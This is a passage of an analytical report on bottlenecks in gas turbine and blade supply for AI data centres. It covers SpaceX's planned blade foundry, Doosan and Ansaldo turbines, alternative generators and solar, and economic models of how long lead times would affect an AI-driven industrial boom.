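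Specialist foundries have sold their production through 2029 or 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Builds In-House Foundry To Boost Gas Turbine Production*. This lets them raise prices, but they are wary of adding too much capacity. 10/12 Industry Report's *Turbine blade manufacturers to benefit from data center power surge* cites Berkshire Hathaway's large write-down on Precision Castparts as one reason for this caution. It also lists limits on expansion, including the supply of special equipment, skilled workers and metals such as nickel and cobalt.

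Aircraft engines take much of the foundries' output. CFM International, a joint venture between GE Aerospace and Safran, delivered 1,030 LEAP engines in the first half of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, according to Argus' *Jet engines driving nickel, PQ titanium demand* (2026). Rolls-Royce delivered 29% more engines for widebody aircraft, and GE Aerospace 21% more. Each engine needs hundreds of cast blades and vanes, so the foundries have probably raised output a lot, unless the engine makers were using up stocks.

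Growth of 41% a year would double output in two years, which is within the AI timescales defined earlier. One good year after a shortage suggests that existing plants can deliver considerably more than they did in 2025, but it doesn't show that the foundries could keep growing at this rate. Power stations can't use the blades that go into aircraft engines, and airlines also need spare parts for the older aircraft they are keeping in service.

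More equipment is on the way. The table covers the projects most relevant to turbine castings and their alloys, with details from Argus.

| Company and site | New equipment | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safran, Rennes (France) | turbine casting plant | 2027 |
| ATI, North Carolina | vacuum melting furnace, about 9,000 tonnes a year | second half of 2027 |
| Special Melted Products, Britain | one vacuum melting furnace and four remelting furnaces | 2028 |
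| Doncasters, Alabama | $50 million superalloy plant | no date |

ATI's furnace will raise the company's capacity by only 8% to 10%. Much of the metal from the new melting furnaces will probably go into forged discs, which carry the blades. Extra alloy also doesn't produce more blades unless someone adds casting furnaces. Of the dated projects in the table, only Safran's will clearly add casting furnaces, and Safran makes aircraft engines.

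### GE Aerospace buys a supplier

In September 2026 GE Aerospace agreed to buy CPP for $11.75 billion. GE Aerospace and the turbine maker GE Vernova became separate companies when General Electric split up, so the purchase does not give GE Vernova its own foundry. GE Aerospace (2026) said it wanted to support demand for commercial engines, spare parts and defence. CPP also serves power customers, who now have reason to worry about the priority of their orders. If CPP's furnaces are full, GE Aerospace will be tempted to put its own engines first, just as GE Vernova could favour its own transformers after buying Trench.

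The $11.75 billion price is about 26 times CPP's expected 2027 profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which is roughly $450 million. Few companies know more about turbine blades than GE Aerospace, and it could have built a lot of new foundry space with that money. It chose instead to pay a high price for a business with trained staff and accepted processes. This is only moderate evidence that a new foundry would struggle, because part of the price is for CPP's existing sales and profits.

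GE Aerospace plans to invest more in CPP over time and raise its output. The sale should close in the second half of 2027, so the new owner's investments are unlikely to produce many extra blades before 2028.

### SpaceX's foundry at Bastrop

Musk said on a podcast in February 2026 that blades and vanes were holding up turbine deliveries. On 2 April, SpaceX published *Sr. Operations Engineer, Blades and Vanes Foundry* (2026), an advertisement for someone to manage the construction and start-up of a new foundry and obtain its permits. A second advertisement, *Sr. Materials Engineer, Blades and Vanes Foundry* (2026), followed on 14 April. That job covers equiaxed, directionally solidified and single-crystal parts for gas turbines, and includes planning the qualification tests.

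SpaceX bought about 830 acres in the area between March and June, according to Corey Trinetti of the research newsletter Measured AI, whose findings 董 describes. In July, satellite images showed two buildings next to the company's Starlink factory, where there had been none a year before. The technology publication The Information revealed the foundry plan at the end of August in Vaughan's *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch*. Musk then confirmed the plan on X, saying that in-house casting could bring gas turbines online up to 18 months sooner and calling this "a profound game-changer".

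The buildings are unlikely to cause much delay. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record lists ten months, from October 2024 to August 2025, for a 700,000-square-foot addition at Bastrop. Permits are less certain, since Trinetti found no foundry permits or construction filings in the state's records, and Deccan Chronicle described the environmental filings as still pending. The project's cost is also unclear, because the figures in Foundry Management & Technology's *I've Got a Job for You*, $280 million and more than a million square feet, are probably for an earlier expansion of the Starlink site.

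In early September SpaceX was still looking for people to install the machines. *Manufacturing Engineer, Blades and Vanes* (2026) advertises a job testing equipment at the suppliers' factories and then getting it working at Bastrop. The equipment includes vacuum furnaces, wax and ceramic injection machines, and lines for dipping the shells. Eight days later SpaceX advertised for the production manager who will hire the team to run it.

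SpaceX discussed its power plans again on its 20 October earnings call. According to 东方财富网's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026), the company is relying on casting its own blades to avoid the delivery times that hold back its competitors. It has given no opening date for the foundry and has not publicly reported a first casting. If the main machines start during 2027 and the staff need about a year to get good results, the first dependable supply would come in 2028, which would be fast for a new foundry making single-crystal parts.

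The foundry will therefore be too late for Musk's nearest target. In August Musk told investors that SpaceX hoped to have 20 gigawatts of power and cooling online by the end of 2027, and would probably get close to 15 even with delays, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). To meet that target, SpaceX will have to use equipment containing other firms' blades, or other sources of power.

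### Which turbines would take the parts?

SpaceX has not named a turbine model or a partner. It could cast parts for one of the three big makers in exchange for earlier turbine deliveries, make spare blades for turbines it already owns, or eventually build its own turbine. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think commercial SpaceX turbine products could be several years away, according to Manufacturing Today's *Why SpaceX is moving into gas turbine manufacturing*. Some of the castings may go into rockets instead. SpaceX advertises the jobs under Starship, its largest rocket, and Foundry Management & Technology suggests the foundry could supply the turbopumps that feed fuel to rocket engines.

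Whether the 18-month claim is realistic depends on whether it applies to GE Vernova's whole order book or only to SpaceX's own turbines. To clear its June 2026 order book 18 months sooner than it would at 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would have to build about 27 gigawatts a year from the start. That isn't realistic, because SpaceX would have to supply blades for the extra 7 gigawatts a year immediately, and GE Vernova would need enough shafts, machine tools and assembly workers to use them. Speeding up only SpaceX's own turbines would be much easier, since a maker might deliver them earlier in exchange for a few gigawatts' worth of blades each year.

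Even 7 gigawatts a year might not take many furnaces. Suppose each turbine produces 350 megawatts and needs 500 hot blades and vanes. SpaceX would then need 10,000 good parts a year. If one furnace casts 16 parts a day for 300 days a year, that would take about six furnaces at a 38% yield and three at 74%. All of these inputs are guesses, and a real plant would need spare machines. But SpaceX could easily buy six furnaces, and getting good crystals out of them would be harder.

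### Money and rocket experience

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026, according to SpaceX (2026), and spent $18.4 billion on capital projects in the second quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion foundry would cost about as much as SpaceX spends on capital projects in five days.

SpaceX also has much more to gain from speed than an ordinary foundry does. Its AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter and about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the time of the October call. That is roughly $18 billion a year per gigawatt, although some of the revenue comes from subscriptions and advertising. Bringing one gigawatt online 18 months sooner could add more than $20 billion in sales if the chips are ready and rental prices hold. SpaceX could therefore run the foundry at a yield low enough to bankrupt a company that sells blades, and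 keep paying for scrap while its staff learned.

SpaceX's rocket work should help too. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, says that castings for the turbopumps of its Raptor engine use the same alloys, furnaces and skilled workers as blades for data centre turbines, so the two businesses could share the foundry's costs. But a power station blade has to resist creep for years, while a turbopump runs for only minutes at a time. SpaceX seems to know it needs outside experience, since it prefers candidates for the materials job who have spent at least five years on single-crystal or directionally solidified castings.

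### Design rights and qualification

SpaceX's money is less useful for getting the designs. A turbine maker normally owns the drawings for its blades and may also control the alloy and the coating recipe. SpaceX could copy a blade by measuring it, but it would still have to work out the heat treatment and might infringe patents. It needs a licence or a partner for the newest turbines.

If blades really are limiting production, another foundry would help the turbine makers deliver more machines. But their maintenance business includes replacing worn blades, and a customer that can cast its own spares might buy fewer from them. A turbine maker that partnered with SpaceX would probably want it to promise to use the drawings only for agreed turbines.

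A maker then has to qualify the castings. If one blade breaks at full speed, the pieces can wreck the rows behind it, so engineers cut up sample castings, stretch them at high temperature and test finished blades in a working turbine. A trial of 8,000 hours takes about 11 months of continuous running, and more spending won't shorten it. SpaceX could avoid some of the wait by using the blades in its own turbines before the trial ends and accepting the risk of an expensive failure, which a utility with customers to protect could hardly do.

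Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, believes Musk can carry out the plan. Jigar Shah, who ran the US government's energy loan office under President Biden, replied that people who think so don't know how to build infrastructure. Shares fell 8% at Howmet, 3% at GE Vernova and 4.4% at Siemens Energy around the time of Musk's announcement. Omid Vaziri of Bloomberg Intelligence saw the plan mainly as confirmation of how scarce turbine capacity had become.

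Patel is probably right that SpaceX will make some usable parts. It will probably succeed first with equiaxed vanes, which are easier to cast and don't have to withstand the pull of a spinning rotor. Even those could help by freeing space at established foundries for blades that are harder to cast. The promised 18 months is much more doubtful. GE Vernova's latest reservations are due in 2031, so SpaceX would need a comparable turbine running by mid-2030 at the latest. The earlier dates below are estimates of what that would require.

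| Result | Latest date consistent with Musk's claim |
| --- | --- |
| Texas grants the foundry's environmental permits | mid-2027 |
| Single-crystal blades pass inspection at a steady yield | mid-2028 |
| A turbine maker approves the castings, or SpaceX shows a working turbine of its own | mid-2029 |
| A large turbine starts regular operation with SpaceX blades | mid-2030 |

The inspection result will be the most informative early sign, especially if SpaceX publishes its yield. A photograph of one good blade would mean little, because the hard part is making thousands. Approval by GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi would be stronger evidence, since each would suffer if the blades failed.

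## How data centres get power without waiting for the three main turbine makers

A developer who needs a large gas turbine before 2031 can try a smaller manufacturer or buy a different kind of machine. So far the shortage seems to have affected what data centres buy more than whether they open. American projects have ordered turbines from South Korea and Italy, as well as piston engines, small turbines and fuel cells, often for delivery in 2027. Most of these alternatives burn more gas or cost more per kilowatt than a large combined-cycle station, but an AI company can easily pay the difference. Volume is a harder problem than cost, because most of these makers are small and some already have long queues.

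### How long Doosan took to enter the market

Doosan Enerbility, the South Korean company that also forges reactor parts, started developing its own large gas turbine in 2013. It had just failed to buy the Italian turbine maker Ansaldo, according to KED Global's *Doosan gears up to develop world's 1st hydrogen gas turbine* (2024). Foreign companies were reluctant to share their technology, so engineers from dozens of private and state research groups joined a national project, Aju News reported in 2019.

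The dates below come from Aju News; Argus Media's *Korea’s Kowepo launches 270MW gas turbine in CHP plant* (2023); KED Global's *Doosan Enerbility defies doubters about homegrown gas turbines*; and two articles in the Korean business newspaper Asia Business Daily, *Interview with Yook Simkyun, Head of Technology Innovation at Doosan Enerbility* and *Gas Turbine Shortage Amid Data Center Boom*. The last date is from 고 (2026), *두산에너빌, 美 스페이스XAI에 가스터빈 수출…출하식 개최*.

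| Date | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | Doosan starts development |
| September 2019 | final assembly of the first turbine, of 270 megawatts |
| March 2023 | first ignition at Gimpo, near Seoul |
| July 2023 | commercial operation |
| October 2024 | planned end of an 8,000-hour trial |
| mid-2025 | a 380-megawatt model passes its full-load test |
| October 2025 | first export order, for two 380-megawatt turbines |
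| October 2026 | a 380-megawatt turbine for SpaceX's AI business is ready to ship |

Doosan took 12 years to go from the start of development to an export order, but some of that time had little to do with the technology. When workers assembled the first turbine, its power station had not been built, and Doosan was in a financial crisis. A company with a site ready might have had the turbine running within a year. With six years of development before that and 15 months of trial running after it, the total would be a little over eight years, so a similar company that started today would be selling proven turbines in about 2035.

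Few companies would start from as strong a position as Doosan. Yook Simkyun, its head of technology, told Asia Business Daily that some of its engineers had worked there for more than 30 years. From 2018 Doosan also worked with a Korean utility on hot parts for an existing type of turbine (Cook, 2026, *Doosan Enerbility Secures Another Large-Scale Turbine Order with U.S. Client*). AI could reduce the time it takes to design a turbine with more than 40,000 parts, but it could not shorten the 8,000-hour trial.

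Money was a smaller obstacle. Aju News put the cost of the project at about 1.06 trillion won ($890 million), and Asia Business Daily reports that Doosan's chairman announced a 1 trillion won investment in 2013. KED Global gives 6 trillion, which is probably a mistake or includes other spending. A big technology company could afford to develop a turbine at either cost, but the turbines would arrive too late for the present shortage. The useful newcomers are therefore the ones that began more than ten years ago, when few people wanted another turbine maker.

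### What Doosan can deliver

In March 2026 Doosan won a contract to supply an American data centre with seven 380-megawatt turbines and their generators, with one set due each month from May 2029. According to Cook, this brought its American orders to 12 turbines and its total orders to 23. *Doosan on track for growth as portfolio aligns with AI industry* (Nam, 2026) reports that five of the 12 are for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

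Doosan's next American orders were for steam turbines, two in March and four in May, each of 370 megawatts (홍, 2026, *텍사스 AI 전력시장 열린다⋯두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 기회*). Adding steam turbines is one of the simplest ways around the shortage. The 12 gas turbines produce about 4.6 gigawatts, and six steam turbines running on their exhaust heat would add 2.2.

Doosan won a large share of American orders for big gas turbines in the first half of 2026, but all seven of its orders seem to come from the March contract, so that share mostly reflects one customer's decision. Buyers ordered 29 turbines of at least 215 megawatts in that period, of which GE Vernova won 13, Mitsubishi eight, Doosan seven and Siemens Energy one, according to 한 (2026), in *‘가스터빈 다크호스’ 두산에너빌, 美 시장서 전통 강호 獨에 압승*. In the largest and most efficient class, Doosan won seven of 18, according to 김 (2026), in *두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 공급 '첫발'*.

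Doosan's lead time has grown quickly. The turbine it finished in October 2026 was probably for the export order of a year earlier, a lead time of about 12 months. The customer that signed in March 2026 will wait 38 months for its first turbine and 44 for its last. Some of that wait may suit the customer's own construction schedule, but it also fits the queue formula. Doosan makes about eight large turbines a year, so the 16 it had sold before March would take up to two years to clear, and building a new turbine takes perhaps another year.

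Doosan plans to make 12 turbines a year by 2028, according to 한. If the increase takes two years, output will grow by 22% a year, a rate that doubles it in about three and a half years. That is faster than GE Vernova's plan but still slow compared with AI timescales, and 12 turbines have a combined capacity of only about 4.6 gigawatts. Supplying the March customer with one turbine a month from May to November 2029 would take the factory's entire output for those months, unless Doosan builds some of the turbines early.

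Even Doosan appears to be cautious about demand. It aims for 45 cumulative orders by 2030, only 22 more than it had in March 2026, or about five a year. Nam reports a longer-term target of more than 100 orders by 2034, but 한 reports 105 by 2038. If the later date is right, the enlarged factory would run well below capacity.

A planned power station at Encinal, Texas, will test how much turbine-making capacity is left. The American and Korean governments support the $22.3 billion project, which would supply a 5-gigawatt AI campus from 6,472 megawatts of combined-cycle plant. The first part should open in 2029 and the rest by 2032, but as of October 2026 the developers had not chosen a turbine supplier, 홍 reports. With one steam turbine for every two gas turbines, the station would need about 12 of Doosan's gas turbines, a full year's output at its 2028 rate. The turbines for the first phase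 would have to arrive by early 2029, before the March customer's turbines. The 2029 opening therefore looks doubtful unless one of the developers already has a place in another maker's queue.

Cho Jae-won, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told Nam that more than 70% of the roughly 1,000 gigawatts of gas projects under development worldwide had not announced or chosen a turbine supplier. Most of these projects may never go ahead. But supplying turbines for a tenth of those roughly 700 gigawatts would keep Doosan's enlarged factory busy for 15 years.

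### Ansaldo's return

Ansaldo, the company Doosan failed to buy, has returned to the American market much faster than Doosan entered it. In 2026 it sold eight AE64.3A turbines to Pacifico Energy for a data centre project in Texas, with the first deliveries due in 2027. Modern Power Systems' *Ansaldo returns to US market with Texas gas turbine order* reports that the company had not sold a turbine for a new American power station in more than 30 years.

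Ansaldo did not have to develop or prove a new turbine. More than 70 of the existing model are in service around the world, the American Public Power Association reports, and a gearbox matches the turbine's speed to the 60-hertz frequency of the American grid. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) links the company's return to the equipment shortage. When prices rise, a manufacturer with a proven design and some free capacity can respond within a year or two.

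The order is small, however. Each turbine produces about 80 megawatts, so all eight together produce less power than two of Doosan's. In October 2026 Ansaldo and Hitachi Energy agreed to develop combined packages of turbines, generators, transformers and grid equipment, partly for data centres, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ansaldo Energia*. Such a package would save developers some engineering work but would not add capacity at either company's factories.

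### Smaller machines

The table compares a large turbine with the main alternatives. The efficiencies are typical for each type of machine, and only the first figure includes a steam turbine.

| Machine | One unit (megawatts) | Recent order | Timing | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large turbine, combined cycle | 380 | seven from Doosan, March 2026 | delivery May to November 2029 | above 60% |
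| Small heavy-duty turbine | about 80 | eight from Ansaldo, mid-2026 | delivery from 2027 | about 36% |
| Small industrial turbine | 28 | ten from Baker Hughes, early 2026 | delivery from 2027 | about 29% |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 42 | 1,210 megawatts from Boom | delivery from 2027 | about 40% |
| Piston engine | up to about 19 | 673 megawatts from AB Energy, September 2025 | running late 2027 to mid-2028 | 45% to 50% |
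| Fuel cell | less than 1 | Bloom Energy, for Oracle | delivered in about 55 days | 50% to 60% |

Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company that also makes turbines, sold ten of them to the power developer Twenty20 Energy for sites in Georgia and Texas. Baker Hughes has doubled its three-year target for data centre orders to $3 billion, according to JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers*.

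Boom Supersonic, which set out to build a supersonic airliner, is now adapting its engine into a power turbine for the data centre company Crusoe. Baker Hughes will supply 25 generators for the project (Baker Hughes, 2026). Boom has not yet proved its turbine in regular service, so its delivery dates are less reliable than Ansaldo's.

Gas-fired piston engines work like very large car engines, and each drives its own generator. The Finnish company Wärtsilä is supplying 42 of them, 790 megawatts in total, for a Texas data centre that will run without the grid, according to Magazine Industry USA's *Wärtsilä powers Texas data center with 790 MW engine plant*. In October 2025, INNIO Group (2025) announced its largest order ever, for 92 engine packages of 25 megawatts each for the American power company VoltaGrid. The first 400 megawatts of the 673-megawatt order in the table, from Titus Low Carbon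 Ventures (2025), should be running about 27 months after the contract. That includes building the power plant, so the engines should arrive sooner.

Small units need less spare capacity, an advantage that the table leaves out. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare machines in case one fails. If it runs on two 380-megawatt turbines, it needs a third, which adds 50% to the purchase. With 42 engines, four or five spares might be enough. The data centre can also start work as soon as the first few engines arrive.

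A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy expected to deliver fuel cells for an Oracle data centre in 90 days and took about 55, according to *Gas-Fired Power Plants* (2026), an article from the German renewable-energy news service IWR. At that speed, the cells must have come from stock or from a factory with free capacity, so the case is weak evidence of how long a gigawatt would take. In late 2025, Bloom was aiming for an annual production capacity of two gigawatts by the end of 2026. South Korea's Doosan Fuel Cell also won a contract worth 501.4 billion won (about $330 million) to supply American AI data centres through its sister company HyAxiom, according to Hydrogen Fuel News' *Doosan Fuel Cell Wins KRW 501.4 Billion U.S. AI Data Center Deal* (2026).

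### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs neither turbines nor gas, and factories already make enough panels for it to be a substantial alternative. The world installs more than 500 gigawatts of panels a year. By NIAC's five-to-one comparison with conventional plant (see the transformer section), one year's panels produce at least 90 gigawatts on average. IWR estimates that gas turbine factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts of turbines a year.

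The difficulty with solar power is keeping it steady. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about five gigawatts of solar panels, and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last through 16 hours without useful sun. At assumed round prices of $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total would be $8.2 billion. The panels would cover roughly 120 square kilometres, and the data centre would still need another source of power for cloudy weeks. A sunnier site would need fewer panels.

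For most data centres, solar is therefore more practical for saving gas than as the only source of power. It also makes less efficient generators more acceptable, because they run for fewer hours.

### The first months of Colossus

Musk's company xAI began running its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in the summer of 2024. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so xAI brought in small, mobile gas generators. By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted 35 turbines at the site with a capacity of about 420 megawatts. A new substation provided 150 megawatts from the grid in May, and in July the county approved permits for 15 turbines totalling 247 megawatts.

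Each permitted turbine produces about 16 megawatts, so 23 of them would match one of the Doosan machines xAI ordered later. The company could train AI models while it waited for better equipment. Mobile turbines can also move to another site once the grid or a large turbine takes over, so one set could help start several data centres in turn.

xAI moved quickly partly because it ran many turbines before they had air permits. It argued that temporary equipment was exempt, while opponents said the company was breaking the law and polluting nearby neighbourhoods. Other developers may not be able to count on the same treatment, and permits for hundreds of megawatts of small turbines near homes could take longer to get than the turbines.

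### What the extra cost means to an AI company

Prices per kilowatt are hard to compare because they cover different things. IWR expects a large gas turbine alone to cost about $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, while the complete Encinal station comes to about $3,400. Boom's order from Crusoe was worth about $1.25 billion, or a little over $1,000 per kilowatt before installation. Fuel cells are more expensive. The utility American Electric Power agreed in January 2026 to pay about $2.65 billion for roughly 900 megawatts of Bloom's cells, or $2,900 per kilowatt, though they need less building work than a combined-cycle station.

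The cost of fuel depends on efficiency:

fuel cost per megawatt-hour = 3.4 × gas price ÷ efficiency

American gas is usually priced in dollars per million British thermal units, and a megawatt-hour is about 3.4 million of these units. With gas at $4, fuel costs about $23 per megawatt-hour of electricity from a combined-cycle station at 60% efficiency and $39 from a small turbine at 35%. For a data centre that uses one gigawatt all year, small turbines would add about $140 million to the annual fuel bill.

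SpaceX's AI business earns roughly $18 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the extra fuel would cost less than 1% of revenue. If the generating equipment also cost $2,000 more per kilowatt, that would add $2 billion per gigawatt, or about six weeks of revenue. Not all revenue is profit, but most of a data centre's cost is chips, which lose value whether or not they have electricity. Getting power even a few months earlier would probably justify the more expensive machine.

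AI companies can afford to use a less efficient turbine now, while most manufacturers would have to wait for cheaper power. An aluminium smelter, for example, uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the less efficient turbine would add around $220 to the cost of making a tonne, which sells for a few thousand dollars.

### Shared parts and new queues

Some of the alternatives depend on the same suppliers as large turbines. Aeroderivative and small industrial turbines also need cast blades and vanes, and aeroderivatives use many of the same kinds as aircraft engines. According to *Gas-Fired Power Plants*, manufacturers have kept to schedule by delivering some large turbines without complete sets of blades and finishing them on site. They are also repairing and reusing more old parts. If blades are the limit, more orders for small turbines will partly shift the shortage to other customers.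 Piston engines, fuel cells and solar panels avoid most of this competition.

On-site generation can reduce the need for the largest transformers. A power station next to its customer doesn't have to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again at the other end, so many of the transformers can be smaller. A developer that also wants a grid connection, for backup or to sell surplus power, still has to join the queue for a large one. Solar farms need a lot of transformer capacity for the energy they produce.

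Inefficient machines also need bigger gas connections. Generating one gigawatt takes about 3.7 million cubic metres of gas a day at 60% efficiency and 6.4 million at 35%. This helps explain why so many of these projects are in Texas, where developers can build close to gas fields and pipelines. At Encinal, the gas producer Lewis Energy Group is providing the land, gas and water. Elsewhere, building a new pipeline could take as long as waiting for a turbine from one of the three main makers.

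The alternatives are developing queues too. Caterpillar, which makes engines and small turbines, had a record backlog in November 2025 and planned to double its turbine capacity, according to *Caterpillar to Double Gas Turbine Capacity to Feed AI Boom* (Lorinc, 2025). Even so, the smaller makers still had some delivery slots left in mid-2026. Ansaldo could offer delivery in 2027, while GE Vernova's next slots were in 2031.

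The orders described above with Ansaldo, Baker Hughes, Boom, Wärtsilä, INNIO and AB Energy total about 5.9 gigawatts, and Doosan's American gas turbines bring the total to 10.4 gigawatts. The list is incomplete, but SpaceX alone hoped to have 15 to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling online by the end of 2027. Small machines can keep individual projects moving for a few years. If demand for power kept doubling every year or two, the makers of these machines would have to expand as fast as the chip industry. Only solar panels and batteries are already produced in large enough quantities for that to look easy.

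## Whether long lead times would slow an AI-driven industrial boom

Economic models give good reason to think that an economy run by AI systems and robots could double its output about every year, even if some of its equipment took years to arrive. They give less reason to expect a fast start, because the main calculation assumes that buyers order everything in advance from factories that grow as fast as their customers do. At the start of a boom, nobody would have placed those orders, and the makers of turbines, transformers and forgings would have to expand using machines that are already scarce. Long lead times could easily cause a few years of delay at the beginning, and probably much less after that.

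### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. One entry might show how much electricity aluminium smelters use, and another how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, recounts this history. The American government surveys businesses every five years to update its tables, and also records the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

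The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. The simplest case is an economy that makes only machines, which it uses to make more machines. Suppose that $100 worth of machines makes $80 worth of new ones a year, after replacing those that wear out, and that every new machine starts work at once. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. The growth compounds continuously, so:

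doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate

This gives 0.87 years. In a real economy, industries depend on each other, so a steel mill can't double its output unless mines and power stations expand too. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together, and von Neumann's calculation finds the mix of industries that achieves it.

Today's economy grows far more slowly than an AI-driven boom would, mainly because a company that doubled its factories every year would run out of workers to staff them. According to Binder, Americans also consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and AI systems did all the work, factories could produce their own workforce.

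Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a more technical series, applies the calculation to 2017 data on about 400 American industries. The model assumes that AI systems and robots do every job, but that production methods are otherwise the same as in 2017. It also assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000. A robot that worked around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

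| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing have a realistic cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment is a month late and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The supply of ordinary factories and machines is a bigger constraint than the supply of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 0.9 years in the second row would rise only to 1.5. Because of this constraint, machinery would make up 17% of the fastest-growing economy's output, up from 1% today, and construction almost 20%, up from 5%.

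Binder also tested an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Using solar panels and four-hour batteries, and assuming the costs expected in 2030 and no delays, output doubled in about a year and a half. An economy that couldn't get turbines or reactor vessels could therefore still grow quickly. But four hours of storage won't last through a night, so the real doubling time would be longer.

### How delays enter the model

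Delays are expensive in a fast-growing economy because the materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the rest of the economy would grow almost fivefold during a two-year construction project. Binder accounts for this by raising the effective cost of buildings and machines according to the delay before they start producing. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders install some of the materials just before the factory opens.

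With plants running around the clock and no extra mining costs, average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5. A two-year average delay corresponds to about four years of construction, so Binder has tested quite slow building. But none of the tests uses an equipment delay longer than six months, and the table above uses an average of one month. Binder says lead times for individual items range from weeks for standard machinery to over a year for specialised equipment. A buyer who reserved a large gas turbine in 2026 faced a wait of about five years.

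In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each industry its own delays, based on how long a product takes to make once work has started. Binder leaves out the backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers because they reflect "queue depth, not build time". The delay for power transformers is three months, about half the minimum that the U.S. Department of Energy gives for a large one. In the fastest scenario, Binder also removes all regulatory delays.

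Binder keeps only the making time from the queue formula and leaves out the wait before it. This is reasonable for an economy in which every industry grows at the same rate, because a queue gets longer only when orders grow faster than the capacity of the factory that fills them. But it assumes that factories would keep up with orders, and the turbine and transformer shortages raise the question of whether they would.

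The third part also covers ways to grow faster with known methods, with an estimated doubling time of four to eight months. Companies would save on offices, return to some older methods that use more labour and less equipment, and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because by the end of its life the economy would be a billion times larger. The same reasoning could help with long-lead parts, since a turbine that had to run for only five years might use blades that are easier to cast.

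These faster figures deserve less weight than the one-year result. The limits on how far each kind of equipment could be simplified came from the AI model Claude, and Binder says no empirical data on such savings support them.

### The first doubling

An economy can't grow at the von Neumann rate immediately, because it starts with too few of the right factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition. It assumes that AI can do all human work from the first day, and that a planner invests wherever investment speeds growth most while people consume as much as they do now. In the model, machinery and metals output doubles within months, because both industries are small compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity output takes longer to double because the industry is already large and its equipment is expensive.

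If plants run around the clock and the economy invests up to half its output, the first doubling of electricity takes 2.6 years without delays. It takes 4.3 years if new equipment and buildings are six months late on average, and 5.8 years if they are a year late. Each additional six months of delay adds about a year and a half. If that pattern continued, the first doubling would take almost nine years with an average delay of two years. The second doubling is much quicker, taking another 2.3 years in the six-month case.

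Binder's essay rounds this to about four years for the first doubling of electricity and two for the next. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and machine tools would be in short supply. Buyers of turbines and transformers have faced similar price rises and shortages since 2021, even though demand has grown far more slowly than it would in the boom Binder describes.

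The estimate could be too pessimistic because companies will probably have built many robots and machine factories before AI can do every job. The transition would then start from a better position than the American economy of 2017. But Binder notes that investors may need time to redirect their money, and that the first automated construction projects may be slower than later ones.

### Two other arguments for rapid growth

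In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a first stage in which robots can't yet do everything and AI systems direct human workers. This alone, they write, could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". A tenfold rise is a little over three doublings, so output would double about once a year if "a few years" means three or four. In the next stage, fully autonomous factories would build robots and more factories.

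That seems too fast for the plants in the earlier sections. AI direction would help most in factories that have idle equipment and too few skilled workers, as many transformer makers do. A system that guided new workers through each step of winding a coil could bring some of that equipment back into use. But however well workers are directed, they can't dry two large transformers at once in an oven built for one. The Muroran forge had experienced staff and still needed a second giant press to triple its capacity.

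Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use more general growth models. They call growth explosive if world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak. At exactly 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years. In one of their models, investors can buy AI workers just as they buy machines, and growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

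Erdil and Besiroglu use the price of AI chips and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to put the cost of matching a brain at about $15,000. At that cost, the economy has to invest about 20% of its output, which many countries already do. If every worker also needed a $100,000 robot, the required share would be about 83%, although mass production would surely make robots cheaper.

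This model treats capital as a single quantity that can become any kind of equipment, so it cannot represent a queue at one factory. Erdil and Besiroglu report that their models still produce explosive growth when they include investment delays. They also complain that people who expect physical limits to prevent such growth rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow, but they list physical bottlenecks among the important open questions. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

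### What the averages can hide

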